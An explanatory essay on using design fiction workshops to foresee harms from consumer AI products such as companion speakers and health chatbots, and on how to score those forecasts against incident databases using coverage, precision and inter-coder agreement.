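# Design fiction as a way to foresee harms from consumer AI products, and how well it predicts real failures

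## What design fiction is and how its predictions can be scored

Design fiction is the practice of making stories and mock objects from an imagined world where some product already exists, so that others can discuss what living with it would be like. The object might be a user manual, an advertisement, a short film or a page from an invented newspaper. Researchers in human-computer interaction have used design fiction since about 2010, and some use it to look for harms before a company releases a product. They now use it for consumer AI products such as chatbots, voice assistants and talking toys. To check whether the harms they foresee later happen, someone has to compare a list of those harms with a record of what went wrong, and this comparison is the hardest part.

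### Prototypes inside a story

The usual definition comes from the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who called design fiction "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change" in a Slate interview, *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions* (2012). "Diegetic" is a media theory term for "inside the world of the story", so a diegetic prototype is an object that exists and works for the characters, whether or not anyone could build it. Sterling's example is the flat tablet in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which looks so much like an iPad that it came up in the lawsuits between Apple and Samsung. Sterling also distinguished design fiction from hoaxes, because designers want people to take the object seriously for a while but don't try to convince them that it is real.

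Lindley and Coulton's *Back to the Future* (2015) credits Sterling with coining the term "design fiction" in 2005, but Sterling credits the designer Julian Bleecker, in a remark that Bleecker's studio posted on its blog (Near Future Laboratory, 2025). An essay by Bleecker turned the loose idea into a method. Introducing the essay in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), he described the practice as "making things that tell stories". He took the phrase "diegetic prototypes" from David Kirby, who studied technology in films. The essay began as a response to a paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who argued that science fiction shapes future technology as well as anticipating it. If Dourish and Bell are right, a product may resemble an earlier fiction because its makers had seen the fiction, which makes it harder to count the resemblance as a successful prediction.

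Lindley and Coulton broke Sterling's sentence into parts. On their reading, a design fiction creates a story world and prototypes something within it to open a space for discussion. Nearly anything can be prototyped, in nearly any medium, and they mention films, objects, graphics and abstracts of invented academic papers. They think this flexibility is why researchers use the term so loosely, and they ask authors to state what media build the story world, what prototypes appear in it, and what those prototypes do to people and their surroundings. Designers dispute whether anyone should judge design fictions as predictions.

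In *Generative AI and News Consumption*, Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues (2025) wrote six short fictions about AI news apps, with mock images. In one of them, *Together*, Felix comes home to find Junia watching the news. The television detects him and blends their preferences, presenting the news through Lesedi, an artificial anchor whose face and voice suit them both. When either of them watches alone, the anchor and the topics change. Nothing goes wrong in the story, but the experts in journalism, media and technology who discussed the six fictions raised several worries, including that audiences would gradually lose any shared understanding of events.

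Design fiction is the branch of speculative design that depends on prototypes inside a story world. Speculative design is the wider practice of proposing future products to provoke debate. In scenario planning, a related method, an organisation writes several contrasting accounts of future conditions, such as a recession or a new law, and tests its strategy against each. Sterling made a similar distinction when he told Slate that design fiction concentrates on objects and services and not on geopolitics. Red teaming, another related method, requires an existing system. People or programs deliberately try to make it fail, and they observe the failures instead of imagining them.

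### Harms, failure modes and incidents

A harm is a bad effect on a person or group that results from a system's release and use. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system, its makers or its users go wrong and contribute to harm. For example, a chatbot inventing a court case is a failure mode, and the client's loss of money after a lawyer files that case is a harm. Either can occur without the other, since many invented court cases hurt nobody, and a scammer can do great damage with a voice-cloning tool that works as its developer intended.

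An incident is a reported event in which a deployed AI system caused harm or nearly did. This is a working definition; *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025. Incident databases collect these events from news stories, court filings and other public documents, and each has its own rules for what to include.

The AI Incident Database has the most explicit rules for what counts as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm counts only when something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot moving dangerously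 qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects the problem and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer normally does not count if nobody relied on it. Editors file hazards that have not yet hurt anyone as "issues", and they normally exclude thought experiments and speculative scenarios. This last rule is useful here because it keeps design fictions out of the record they would be tested against.

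Other sources define incidents differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, requires a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behaviour, a test that some incidents in the AI Incident Database fail, according to the database itself. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate category, the hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Another large collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, mixes incidents with broader issues. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) puts it at more than 1,500 entries, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more reports. A scorer who chooses among these sources after seeing the predictions can change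 the result considerably, so scorers have to choose beforehand.

### Coverage and precision

Suppose a design fiction exercise ends with a harm register, which is a written list of the foreseen harms, each with its trigger and the people affected. After the product has been on the market for a fixed period, a scorer compiles a second list of the distinct harms on record. Two fractions then describe how well the register did:

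coverage = (recorded harms that the register had foreseen) ÷ (all recorded harms)

precision = (foreseen harms that later appeared on record) ÷ (all foreseen harms)

Suppose a team predicts 20 harms from a companion chatbot. Two years after release, the record shows 15 distinct harms, 6 of which were on the team's list. Coverage is 6/15 = 0.40 and precision is 6/20 = 0.30. The team missed 9 of the recorded harms, and 14 of its predictions have no recorded match so far.

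Usability researchers, who have measured how well experts foresee the trouble people will have with software, call coverage "thoroughness" and precision "validity". Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, credits these definitions to Sears and points out that they match recall and precision, the standard measures for search systems. Neither is much use alone, because a team can push coverage towards 1 by listing everything that comes to mind, even if most of it is wrong, or get a precision of 1 by making a single safe prediction. Andre's compromise is to multiply the two, which gives 0.12 for the chatbot team. This seems too simple for harms, because the product treats both kinds of error alike, and missing a serious injury is far worse than spending an hour on a danger that never arrives. Reporting both numbers is better, and Andre also gives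 versions that weight each problem by its severity.

The example omits the step of grouping the events counted in databases into the types of harm listed in a register. Forty reports of chatbots giving wrong medical advice may count as one harm or several, depending on how the scorer groups them. The example also assumes that each matching entry corresponds to exactly one recorded harm. If a broad entry such as "users receive bad advice" matches four recorded harms, it adds four to the numerator of the coverage fraction but only one to the numerator of the precision fraction.

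The record must also come from outside the exercise. Andre shows that when researchers lack an independent list of real problems and instead pool the predictions of the methods they are comparing, every prediction automatically counts as real, so every method scores a perfect 1 for precision.

### How closely a prediction has to match

Everything above depends on deciding whether a foreseen harm matches a recorded one, and the two can match at different levels of detail. Suppose a register for a voice assistant contains the prediction that, after a power cut, the assistant will repeat a medication reminder and an elderly person living alone will take a double dose. The register estimates that this will happen in perhaps one household in ten thousand each year. A newspaper later reports that a father in his forties asked his assistant whether he had taken his evening tablet. The assistant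 wrongly said no, and he took another.

| Level of match | Foreseen | Recorded | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Accidental overdose | Accidental overdose | Yes |
| Mechanism | Repeated reminder after a power cut | Wrong answer to a question | No |
| Who is affected | Elderly person living alone | Father in his forties | No |
| How often | One household in 10,000 a year | One report, number of users unknown | Cannot tell |

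It is unclear whether the register foresaw this harm. The father would have been protected if a company had responded to the entry by having the assistant refuse all questions about doses, but not if it had only fixed the power-cut bug. A company that knows the kind of harm knows roughly where to worry, but its engineers usually need to know the mechanism before they can change anything.

Scores fall quickly as the standard for a match rises. Suppose all six of the chatbot team's matches hold for the kind of harm, three of them also hold for the mechanism, and two of those three also hold for the people affected. Coverage then falls from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.13, and precision from 0.30 to 0.15 to 0.10, even though the register and record stay the same. A claim that an exercise "foresaw 40% of the harms" means little unless readers know which standard was used.

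Frequency is the hardest level to score. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates unless they know how many people used the system, and public records rarely contain that number. Where usage data exist, researchers can use Andre's frequency weighting, which divides the total occurrences of the foreseen problems by the total occurrences of all the problems. If the 15 recorded harms affected 1,000 people, and the 6 foreseen ones account for 700 of them, weighted coverage is 0.70. The plain score of 0.40 does not show that the harms the team foresaw were the more common ones.

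Someone also has to make the judgement. Andre notes that two observers often describe one problem in very different words, and that experts vary in deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same thing. A sensible precaution is to have two people code the matches independently and then to calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

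Suppose two coders each mark six of the 20 entries as matched and agree on 16 entries overall. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Two coders who each mark 30% of entries as matched would agree on 58% of all entries by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so kappa is only about 0.52. With agreement this low, a difference of one or two matches between registers could easily come from how the coders judged the entries.

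### What distorts the scores

Vague predictions match almost anything. "Some users will lose privacy" is a safe prediction for any connected product in any year. A fiction's score should therefore be compared with that of a generic list of harms, scored in the same way. The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, with nine broad types of harm and sixty-nine subtypes, would make a reasonable generic list. Its nine headings alone, used as a forecast for an unknown product, would probably get very high coverage for kinds of harm, in part because Abercrombie and colleagues drew on the AIAAIC incidents when they wrote the taxonomy. So the two lists must be of equal length, and the generic list must be older than the product's release. If 20 generic entries match five of the chatbot's 15 harms, the fiction's six matches are only one better. Any real advantage should appear in predictions of the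 mechanisms behind harms, because a generic list includes almost none.

When a fiction's warning leads someone to prevent a harm, for example by dropping a feature, the prediction looks like a false alarm and precision falls. Incident databases add to the problem because they usually omit events that a built-in safeguard contained. Suppose that five of the chatbot team's fourteen unmatched entries led to design changes. Precision is 0.30 if those five count as errors, 6/15 = 0.40 if the scorer sets them aside, and 11/20 = 0.55 if they count as successes. No one can say which figure is right, because no one knows whether the harms would have happened without the changes. A dated log that links register entries to design changes would at least let a scorer report the range. Hiding the register from the developers would give a cleaner measurement, but it is hard to defend when the harm is serious.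 Andre lists one usability study that instead counted a problem as valid if the developer changed something because of it. That criterion measures how persuasive a warning was, which is useful to know, but not whether the warning was correct.

A correct prediction can also look like an error if nobody reports the harm. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to publicise their own failures when no law requires it, and that members of the public often fail to report harms too. According to Atherton and McGregor, the AI Incident Database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and may under-represent harms to marginalised groups or inside private organisations. These gaps make design fiction harder to score because it often deals with ordinary life at home, and no newspaper would report that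 a couple like Felix and Junia had slowly stopped agreeing about what was happening in the world.

Missing reports affect coverage and precision differently. Suppose the chatbot caused ten further harms that never reached any database. If five of those were on the register, true coverage is 11/25 = 0.44 and true precision is 11/20 = 0.55. If none were, true coverage is 6/25 = 0.24 and precision stays at 0.30. If the matches are sound, precision measured from public records is therefore a minimum, because later reports can show that unmatched entries on the register were correct. True coverage may be higher or lower than the measured figure, since new reports can add both matches and misses, and a recorded harm that the register lacks remains a miss.

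## How design fiction workshops are run and what they have found

Teams usually run design fiction exercises while a product is still an idea because of the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology is easiest to change when its consequences are hardest to predict. There is no standard procedure. Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) reviewed 32 case studies in *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* because they thought researchers rarely make clear how they structure these activities. Most of the steps described here come from published studies. The last two, a harm register and a set of tests, are additions, because the studies mostly end with themes and advice for designers, which are hard to score.

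### Setting up the story

Suppose a company is planning Bramble, a talking speaker for people who live alone. The workshop organisers first write down what the product does and the world it exists in. Bramble chats, remembers earlier conversations and sends one relative a short note each evening about how the day went. Two years after launch, 200,000 households have one, usually a present from an adult child. It works as advertised on most days, which keeps participants from spending the whole session on an obviously broken product.

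A fiction's premise limits which harms can come up, since nobody will criticise a feature that isn't in the story. Kiskola and colleagues began their fictions about AI news apps with two brainstorming workshops, each with six or seven researchers. Participants worked from descriptions of four invented news readers, two decks of idea cards and a list of things AI can do. The workshops produced 20 concepts, and the first author added 23 more. The team wrote 12 fictions and ended up with six, favouring ideas that had come up repeatedly. This is a sensible way to choose typical products, but it filters out unusual features that can also cause harm.

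Next the organisers make some artefacts. Bramble's product page reads, "Every evening, Bramble lets your family know you're all right." A post on a customer support page reads, "How do I change who gets the note? I'd rather it wasn't my son." The organisers also prepare a recall notice with blank spaces for the defect, the customers affected and the remedy. Participants fill it in at the end, because a finished notice would give them a harm the organisers had already thought of.

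According to Mauri and colleagues, many recent projects that call themselves design fiction offer a scenario but no artefact. Bramble would be weaker as a scenario alone, because a scenario might mention an evening note only in passing. On the product page, the note becomes a promise about someone's health, and the trouble starts with that promise.

Organisers can also present the same product in different settings. *Generative AI Going Awry* (Brubaker, Fiesler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the design researcher Richmond Wong presented an invented information-sharing service first for couples and then for employers. Participants understood privacy differently in the two cases. The Bramble team could write a second product page for landlords of sheltered housing, who would then receive the evening notes. Wong has also used invented headlines and social media posts to bring out slower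 effects that would not appear in a story about one user's day.

The third step puts the product into an ordinary day:

> Irena is 78. Her son Marek gave her Bramble in the spring. He used to phone every evening, but now he reads the note Bramble sends him. On Thursday morning something happened that Irena told Bramble about but didn't want Marek to know. She and Bramble spent the afternoon talking about her tomatoes. Bramble's next note to Marek was due at six o'clock.

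### Finishing the story

The story stops there. Participants write what happened on Thursday morning and what Bramble does at six.

*Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (Liao and Muller, 2019) proposes stopping a story at a decision for participants to make. Liao and Muller, then at IBM Research, tried this partly in a short group workshop at a 2017 conference. In their story *The Nanny Bot*, two parents are going back to work and need someone to look after their baby for an hour or two at the end of the day. They visit an online robot shop, copy the settings that some friends chose for their own nanny, and start to personalise them. Participants then decide what the parents choose.

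Six volunteers did this in interviews or in writing. The interviews were better at bringing out people's reasons, while the writers went further into what happened afterwards. The conference group instead listed the features that the shop would let customers set, because its members might not have agreed on a single robot. Across the formats, people wanted a nanny that was punctual, never had accidents, kept up the family's language and habits, and encouraged the child to spend time with others. They disagreed widely about privacy and how much the robot should decide for itself.

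These are values rather than harms, which suited Liao and Muller's aim of finding values that developers could build into AI systems. Many of them can be restated as harms, though. If parents want a nanny that keeps up the family's language, one possible harm is a child who stops speaking it. The bigger limitation is that the organisers steer the answers. Liao and Muller deliberately put the friends' settings into the story to make participants think about other people's values, so the appearance of that theme should not be treated as a discovery.

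Participants don't always accept the options in the story. In another of Liao and Muller's fictions, the owner of an apple orchard has to choose between robots and migrant workers. Some participants refused to pick one and suggested keeping human workers for the most expensive apples and using robots for the rest.

Suppose eight people who live alone each write an ending to the Bramble story. Several write about money or drink. A retired bus driver writes that Irena slipped in the bathroom and hit her head on the basin. She tells Bramble about it as a joke, and Bramble writes in the evening note that she had a lovely, chatty day. Marek doesn't phone. The woman next to the driver rewrites his ending so that Bramble tells Marek everything, and Irena unplugs it. A third participant dislikes both versions and has Bramble send no note, so Marek wonders why and rings his mother. The driver then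 fills in the recall notice, describing the defect as "notes may say the user is well after the user has reported a fall".

### Expert critique

The participants know what it is like to live alone, but they may not know how the product works or what a fall does to a 78-year-old, so the next step is to give the stories to experts. Kiskola and colleagues describe this step in the most detail. Their eight experts had backgrounds including journalism, media studies, philosophy, political science and computing. Four had helped develop the fictions. The other four were new to them and spent two to three hours answering written questions. All eight then joined one of two four-hour workshops, each covering three fictions. The facilitator asked why each product might be inappropriate or inadequate, and what would have to change to make it acceptable. He also asked how the world would have to change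 for the fiction to be realistic, which usefully tests the premise as well as the product.

Some of the answers were specific enough to check. In the fiction *Zenith*, a friendly AI assistant tells Maya the news, which she usually avoids because it distresses her. One expert asked what Zenith would do after an accident at a power plant, when people need to be told to close their windows. This criticism identifies a trigger, a failure and the people who would be harmed. In *NewsLens*, an app rewrites articles to suit the reader's politics or religion. One expert imagined the app putting a headscarf on someone in every picture because it had stereotyped Islam.

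The experts also raised two other criticisms, which may be more important but which no single incident could prove right. They feared that people who always received softened news would lose the ability to cope with bad events. They also thought the fictions overestimated how much readers want the truth, when many would prefer gossip or a quick read that confirms what they already believe.

The panel was narrow, with eight Finnish experts, most of them social scientists and most of whom had studied AI and digital technology from a critical perspective. They also became co-authors of the paper, and they chose to focus on doubtful assumptions and risks when they analysed the discussions. Kiskola and colleagues accept that many of their findings may be familiar and say that their contribution is the detail. In the power plant example the detail supplies a mechanism, but elsewhere it only illustrates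 a general worry about filter bubbles that long predates the fictions.

For Bramble, the organisers might consult a nurse and a speech engineer. The nurse says that many people of Irena's age take blood thinners, which make a knock on the head more dangerous, so an evening's delay could matter a great deal. She adds that older patients play down their falls, saying "I sat down a bit quickly" and never using the word "fall". The engineer explains that Bramble would write its note from a summary of the whole day's talk. After three hours about tomatoes, that summary would leave out one remark about the bathroom, whether or not Irena had asked for secrecy.

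This changes the prediction. The bus driver thought Bramble would cover up the fall because Irena had asked it to. The engineer thinks Bramble would leave the fall out by accident, which could also happen to users who have no secrets. The kind of harm is the same in both versions, but the engineer's version puts more people at risk, and changing how Bramble handles secrets would not fix the real fault.

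Experts can also reject a good prediction because it sounds unlikely to them. The organisers should record each rejected idea and the reason for rejecting it, so that a scorer can later check whether the critique made the register better or worse.

### From stories to a register and tests

Two people now read all the stories, recall notices and expert comments, and code them into a register. Each entry needs a trigger, a failure and a victim. A workable rule is to split an entry in two whenever the two halves would need different fixes. Three of Bramble's entries might look like this:

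| Trigger | Failure | Victim and harm | Who thought of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions a fall during a long, cheerful day of talk | Evening note says the user is well | User; a head injury goes untreated overnight | Participant, with mechanism corrected by engineer |
| User asks Bramble to keep something private | Bramble tells the relative anyway | User; loses privacy and stops telling Bramble about problems | Participant |
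| Relative gets a reassuring note every day | None, the notes are accurate | User; family members stop phoning | Organisers, in the original story |

The last column is there because the organisers, not the participants, wrote the lost phone calls into the story. If that harm later happens, the organisers should get the credit for predicting it.

The team can then turn the first entry into a test. They write 40 conversations in which a user has had a fall. In half of them the user says so plainly, and in the other half she hints at it in the way the nurse described. Some users ask for secrecy. The team writes another 20 conversations with no fall. Because Bramble's replies vary, the team runs each conversation ten times and reads the evening notes. A note fails if it says or implies that the user is well after a fall, or if it alarms the relative when nothing has happened.

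Suppose Bramble gives false reassurance in 4 of the 200 runs with a plainly reported fall (2%) and in 62 of the 200 runs with a hint (31%). The nurse's remark about how patients talk was then the most useful contribution. The engineers change Bramble and repeat the test, and none of the 400 runs fails. When *n* independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/400, or 0.75%. If users mention 10,000 falls a year, 75 false reassurances would still be compatible with the result. The real limit is higher, because ten runs of one conversation are not independent and because the team invented all the conversations.

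The second entry needs testing at the same time as the first, because the easiest way for Bramble to pass the first test is to tell Marek about every fall, which is what made Irena unplug it in the other ending. The participant who had Bramble send no note found a way to pass both tests, as long as Marek knows that a missing note means he should ring. The third entry can't be tested this way, because someone would have to follow real families for months and count their phone calls.

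### What teenagers and engineers foresaw

*Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent example with ordinary users. In the summer of 2024, the researchers interviewed 16 Americans aged 13 to 17 about four fictional health products, which they had developed with two doctors who specialise in internal medicine and paediatrics. Each product had a version close to what existed at the time and a more advanced version, and the interviewers showed a picture and a few sentences for each.

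| Product | Current version | Future version | Some concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScribeBot | Summarises a doctor's appointment | Also films the patient's face and body | Misunderstandings; parents finding out; being recorded |
| HealthRisk AI | Scores a patient's risk of illness | Prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval | Errors on mental health and rare illnesses; no human check |
| Wellbeing AI | Tracks habits and gives advice | Reads emotions from the face and alerts a doctor | Wrong data; relying on it too much; intrusive tracking |
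| MedHealthGPT | Discusses symptoms and gives support | Acts as a therapist and diagnoses mental illness | Misdiagnosis; no human understanding |

The most distinctive concern was that parents might learn what teenagers told their doctors. One participant described a scenario in which a teenager told a doctor about a mental health problem, ScribeBot recorded it, and the doctor passed it on to a parent. Another thought that teenagers who were trying to stop using drugs would find it even harder to talk with an AI listening. An adult design team could easily miss the risk of disclosure to parents, since adults tend to think of a privacy breach as data reaching a company or a criminal. An engineer could act on the prediction by changing who can read the summaries.

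The teenagers were much vaguer about security. Most were uneasy about ScribeBot leaking their medical data but could not say how a leak would happen. Few minded if Wellbeing AI leaked their sleep or exercise records, and one asked, "What's someone gonna do with that information?" Lee and colleagues suggest that the teenagers were probably unaware of many of the risks. People seem to foresee harms best in situations they already know, and these teenagers knew far more about keeping things from their parents than about how data brokers use sleep records.

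Another gap is that Lee and colleagues' summary of concerns about MedHealthGPT does not mention users becoming emotionally attached to the chatbot, or the chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves, even though the fiction had it giving therapy to teenagers. Participants' main worries were that it would misdiagnose people and lack human understanding. Some thought it would help teenagers who were too embarrassed to talk to an adult, for instance about addiction.

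How often a concern came up in these interviews is weak evidence of how likely or serious it is. The interviewers asked directly about concerns and themselves raised sensitive subjects such as sexual health and drug use. The sample was also unusual. Fourteen of the 16 participants were girls, most were 16 or 17, and most came from two summer programmes for students interested in healthcare careers. None mentioned having a serious illness.

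In 2022, Shamika Klassen and Casey Fiesler published a classroom exercise for computing students based on the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. In the exercise, which Fiesler calls the "Black Mirror Writers Room", people invent stories about what might go wrong with a technology in the future. The aim is to practise ethical speculation so that they can later apply it to real projects. The stories focus more on how people use working technology than on malfunctions. Fiesler says in the paper by Brubaker and colleagues that researchers and companies have since used the exercise, and that groups have often chosen AI as their subject in recent years. Companies have also used design fiction on their own products.

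At Microsoft, one of those companies, John Tang's research group was developing "Dittos", AI agents that look and sound like a particular person and attend meetings in that person's place. Tang and his colleagues adapted the Black Mirror exercise for two "Dark Ditto" workshops with their own researchers, engineers and interns. In one of the resulting stories, an employee gets round a rule that allows each person only one Ditto. By sending many Dittos to meetings, he gathers more information than any human could, becomes very powerful in the company and realises that the company doesn't need so many employees.

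Tang concluded from this story that Microsoft could design Dittos carefully and still have little control over the outcome, because its customers would write the rules for using them. Testing the software before release would probably not reveal this problem, since every Ditto in the story works properly. Tang also reports that the workshops helped shape the design while the product was still being developed. But he doesn't list the changes, so nobody outside the team can tell which harms, if any, the workshops prevented.

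### Ten papers about threats

These studies belong to a larger literature, and only a small part of it is chiefly about foreseeing harm. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, for papers that used scenarios to explore the future of new technologies. They covered January 2015 to January 2025, screened 555 records and kept 59 papers. They then sorted the papers by main aim:

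| Main aim | Papers |
|---|---|
| Gather people's needs and values | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine future technology | 12 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore perceptions of novel technologies | 5 |

Of the ten papers on threats, one from 2019 examined the risks to children who use programmable connected devices, and one from 2020 put scenarios into a role-playing game that helped software developers find security threats. Three from 2022 and 2023 dealt with virtual or augmented reality, including ways to manipulate what people perceive or remember. The four papers about AI all appeared in 2024, and one of them compared human experts with language models in a war game. None of the ten is mainly about a consumer chatbot. The review also includes a paper that collected the public's own stories about chatbots, but under needs and values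 rather than threats.

Barnett and colleagues don't report that any of the 59 teams went back later to see whether their scenarios had come true. This is only weak evidence that no team did, because Barnett and colleagues don't seem to have looked for such checks. They recorded who wrote the scenarios, who evaluated them, what medium they used and how much power participants had. "Evaluation" here means that people read a scenario and reacted to it. One enthusiastic participant in a study of AI harms asked, "Why the heck didn't we think like this before?" This shows that the exercise felt useful to someone who had been frustrated by more abstract tools, but it doesn't show that the harms were real.

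The lack of follow-up is understandable. Forty of the 59 papers came out between 2022 and 2024, so little time had passed when Barnett and colleagues did their search. They also write that scenarios do not predict the future, and a researcher who holds that view has no particular reason to check whether scenarios came true. But some of the older papers can now be checked. The study of children and connected devices is seven years old, and its scenarios could be compared with what has happened since.

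### Whose imagination

Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt made a more basic criticism in 2021, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. They argued that popular design fictions rarely represent marginalised people and centre on the needs of "white affluent citizens from financially-wealthy countries". Several of the exercises above had similarly narrow groups of participants. The Finnish experts were all researchers, the Dark Ditto teams worked at Microsoft, and most of the teenagers came from programmes at a university.

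Who takes part in a workshop affects its predictions as well as its fairness. If no participant belongs to a certain group, the register will probably miss harms that mainly affect that group. Public incident records may miss them too, in which case a scorer comparing the two lists would overestimate the register's coverage.

The 12 papers on marginalised groups answer the criticism directly. Five involved Black people and other people of colour, four involved people with disabilities or chronic illnesses, two involved indigenous communities and one involved Iraqi refugees in Australia. The researchers often adapted the materials to suit the participants. One team made audio fictions for blind people and people with low vision, and another drew wordless storyboards for a community in Morocco where many people cannot read. In Namibia and Angola, ovaHimba participants walked through their communities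 together and talked about the technology they would like there.

These papers were mostly about what people wanted, though. The people whose harms are most likely to be missing have had the least say in the exercises that list harms. According to the review's tables, people without professional expertise wrote the scenarios by themselves in six of the 12 papers on marginalised groups, but in only one of the ten papers on threats. Barnett and colleagues also graded how much control participants had, and none of the ten threat papers reached the top grade, in which participants jointly run the process and have authority over the outcome.

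For *Hopeful Failure* (2026), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues ran two 90-minute online workshops with ten Black Americans in total, all of whom had used AI tools. They adapted a Surrealist drawing game in which each player adds part of a figure without seeing the rest. Participants wrote the beginning of one story, the climax of another and the end of a third, seeing only some of what others had written. Basoah, who is also Black American, ran the sessions himself so that participants would not have to explain their cultural references.

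He asked the participants to imagine a world where AI and people live together in harmony, but they kept writing about breakdowns. In one story, an AI assistant cooks the wrong meals, mixes up a student's meetings and sends gibberish in text messages. In another, a woman relies on translating glasses that can't process a speaker's tone and accent, and the speaker storms off. In two stories, governments or other powers force people to have AI in their brains.

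The translation story led to the most concrete discussion of harm. One participant said that people sometimes don't understand her because of her dialect, and another feared that speakers of small languages would give them up if AI systems didn't support them. Basoah and colleagues had primed participants to think about such harms. They began the workshop by reminding them of an earlier session about AI writing tools, where the same participants had discussed cultural exclusion and the possible erasure of African American English. The first participant was also describing something that already happens to her. Her problem is still worth recording on a register, because a team whose members all speak standard English might never write it down.

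The stories also show what people do after a failure, which a list of harms usually leaves out. The student with the broken assistant goes back to a paper calendar and gets help from people in the neighbourhood. A woman who relies on a smartwatch to run her life loses it and slowly learns to manage without it. Basoah and colleagues call this "hopeful failure" and treat it as a sign of resourcefulness. How people cope also affects how serious a harm is. Irena's fall is much less dangerous if a neighbour looks in every evening, so Bramble's register could note which users have someone to check on them and which depend on the speaker alone.

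The study had only ten participants, all aged 18 to 34, and eight had a bachelor's degree, so its findings can't be generalised to all Black Americans. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that these participants foresaw harms that others would have missed. Organisers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving the Bramble story to several groups of equal size and counting the entries that only one group produced. A group whose members often have to repeat themselves to voice assistants might write that Irena reported her fall clearly but Bramble didn't understand her accent.

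## Arguments over whether fiction can forecast

Many design researchers would object to scoring a harm register at all, because they make fictions to start discussions and don't regard them as predictions. A company that chooses its tests from a register has to disagree at least in part, since it devotes some of its limited testing days to events in a story on the chance that they will happen.

### The case for discussion

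Lindley and Coulton see design fiction as a way to open a space for discussion, and they don't want to force it to produce verifiable theories. They take this view of its purpose from the designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby.

Dunne and Raby (2013), in *Speculative Everything*, call predicting the future "a pointless activity" because predictions about technology have failed so often. They sort futures with a diagram of widening cones, adapted from one by the futurologist Stuart Candy. The narrowest cone holds probable futures, which are what will happen unless a war or a financial crash intervenes. The next holds plausible futures, where scenario planners work, and a wider one holds possible futures, where Dunne and Raby place their own scenarios. They require these scenarios to be scientifically possible and to follow from the present through a believable series of events.

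Neither condition concerns how likely the scenario is. Yet in the same chapter Dunne and Raby write that factors behind undesirable futures "can be spotted early on and addressed or at least limited". This is a modest forecasting claim, because spotting such a factor requires some belief about where it leads.

A fiction can start a worthwhile discussion without predicting anything. *"Design fiction" skirts reality to provoke discussion and debate* (Bownds, 2020) excerpts an essay by David Adams about a paper presented at a computer science conference in London in 2015. The paper described an invented pilot project in which four elderly retirees flew surveillance drones around a town to catch illegal parkers and people who didn't clean up after their dogs. The paper and its video set off a lively argument about the ethics and regulation of drones.

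Researchers who study how to govern new technologies have a similar view. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes the work of a centre at Arizona State University that studied the social side of nanotechnology. Guston uses "anticipatory governance" to mean a society's ability to manage a technology "while such management is still possible", and he insists that anticipating is different from predicting. His centre gave people several plausible futures to discuss instead of one forecast to act on. Its staff wrote short scenes based on the scientific literature and asked working scientists to remove technical mistakes.

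Guston also reports that one of the centre's workshops, on a device for diagnosing disease before symptoms appear, led the scientists to change the focus of their research. This is good evidence that scenarios can influence people, but it also complicates the claim that scenarios aren't forecasts. Scientists who change direction after reading a scenario have presumably decided that something in it could happen.

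### What practitioners accept as good work

The fullest account of how to judge design fiction is itself partly fiction. Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum (2020), in *Evaluating Design Fiction*, wrote five reviews of an imaginary conference paper, with verdicts from "definite reject" to "definite accept". They then showed that each reviewer was applying the standards of a different tradition. With thought experiments, which none of the five reviewers fully adopted, this makes six sets of standards:

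| Tradition | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|
| Critical design | Does it make people question what they took for granted? |
| Literary theory | What assumptions does it reveal, and does it explore the consequences thoroughly? |
| Studio criticism | How could the designers push the work further? |
| User studies | What do people's reactions show about their hopes, fears and confusions? |
| Scenarios and personas | Does it give designers specific guidance? |
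| Thought experiments | What beliefs about possible or desirable technology does it bring into the open? |

Baumer and colleagues explicitly rule out "predictive power" as a goal for narrative fictions, along with realism and plausibility. They admit that nobody would want to build a bridge based on a story about one, but they think stories do better with social questions, because the stories people tell about their world are part of how that world works.

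Their main principle, though, is that the standard for judging a fiction depends on the kind of knowledge it is supposed to produce. It would be silly to mark down the drone paper because no town adopted its scheme. But if a team uses a fiction to decide which failures to test for, by the same principle it is fair to check the harms it depicts against later events. The scenario tradition already comes close to this. Baumer and colleagues give the example of using a set of scenarios to work out whether a cash machine could ever pay out without a PIN, which is a question with a right answer.

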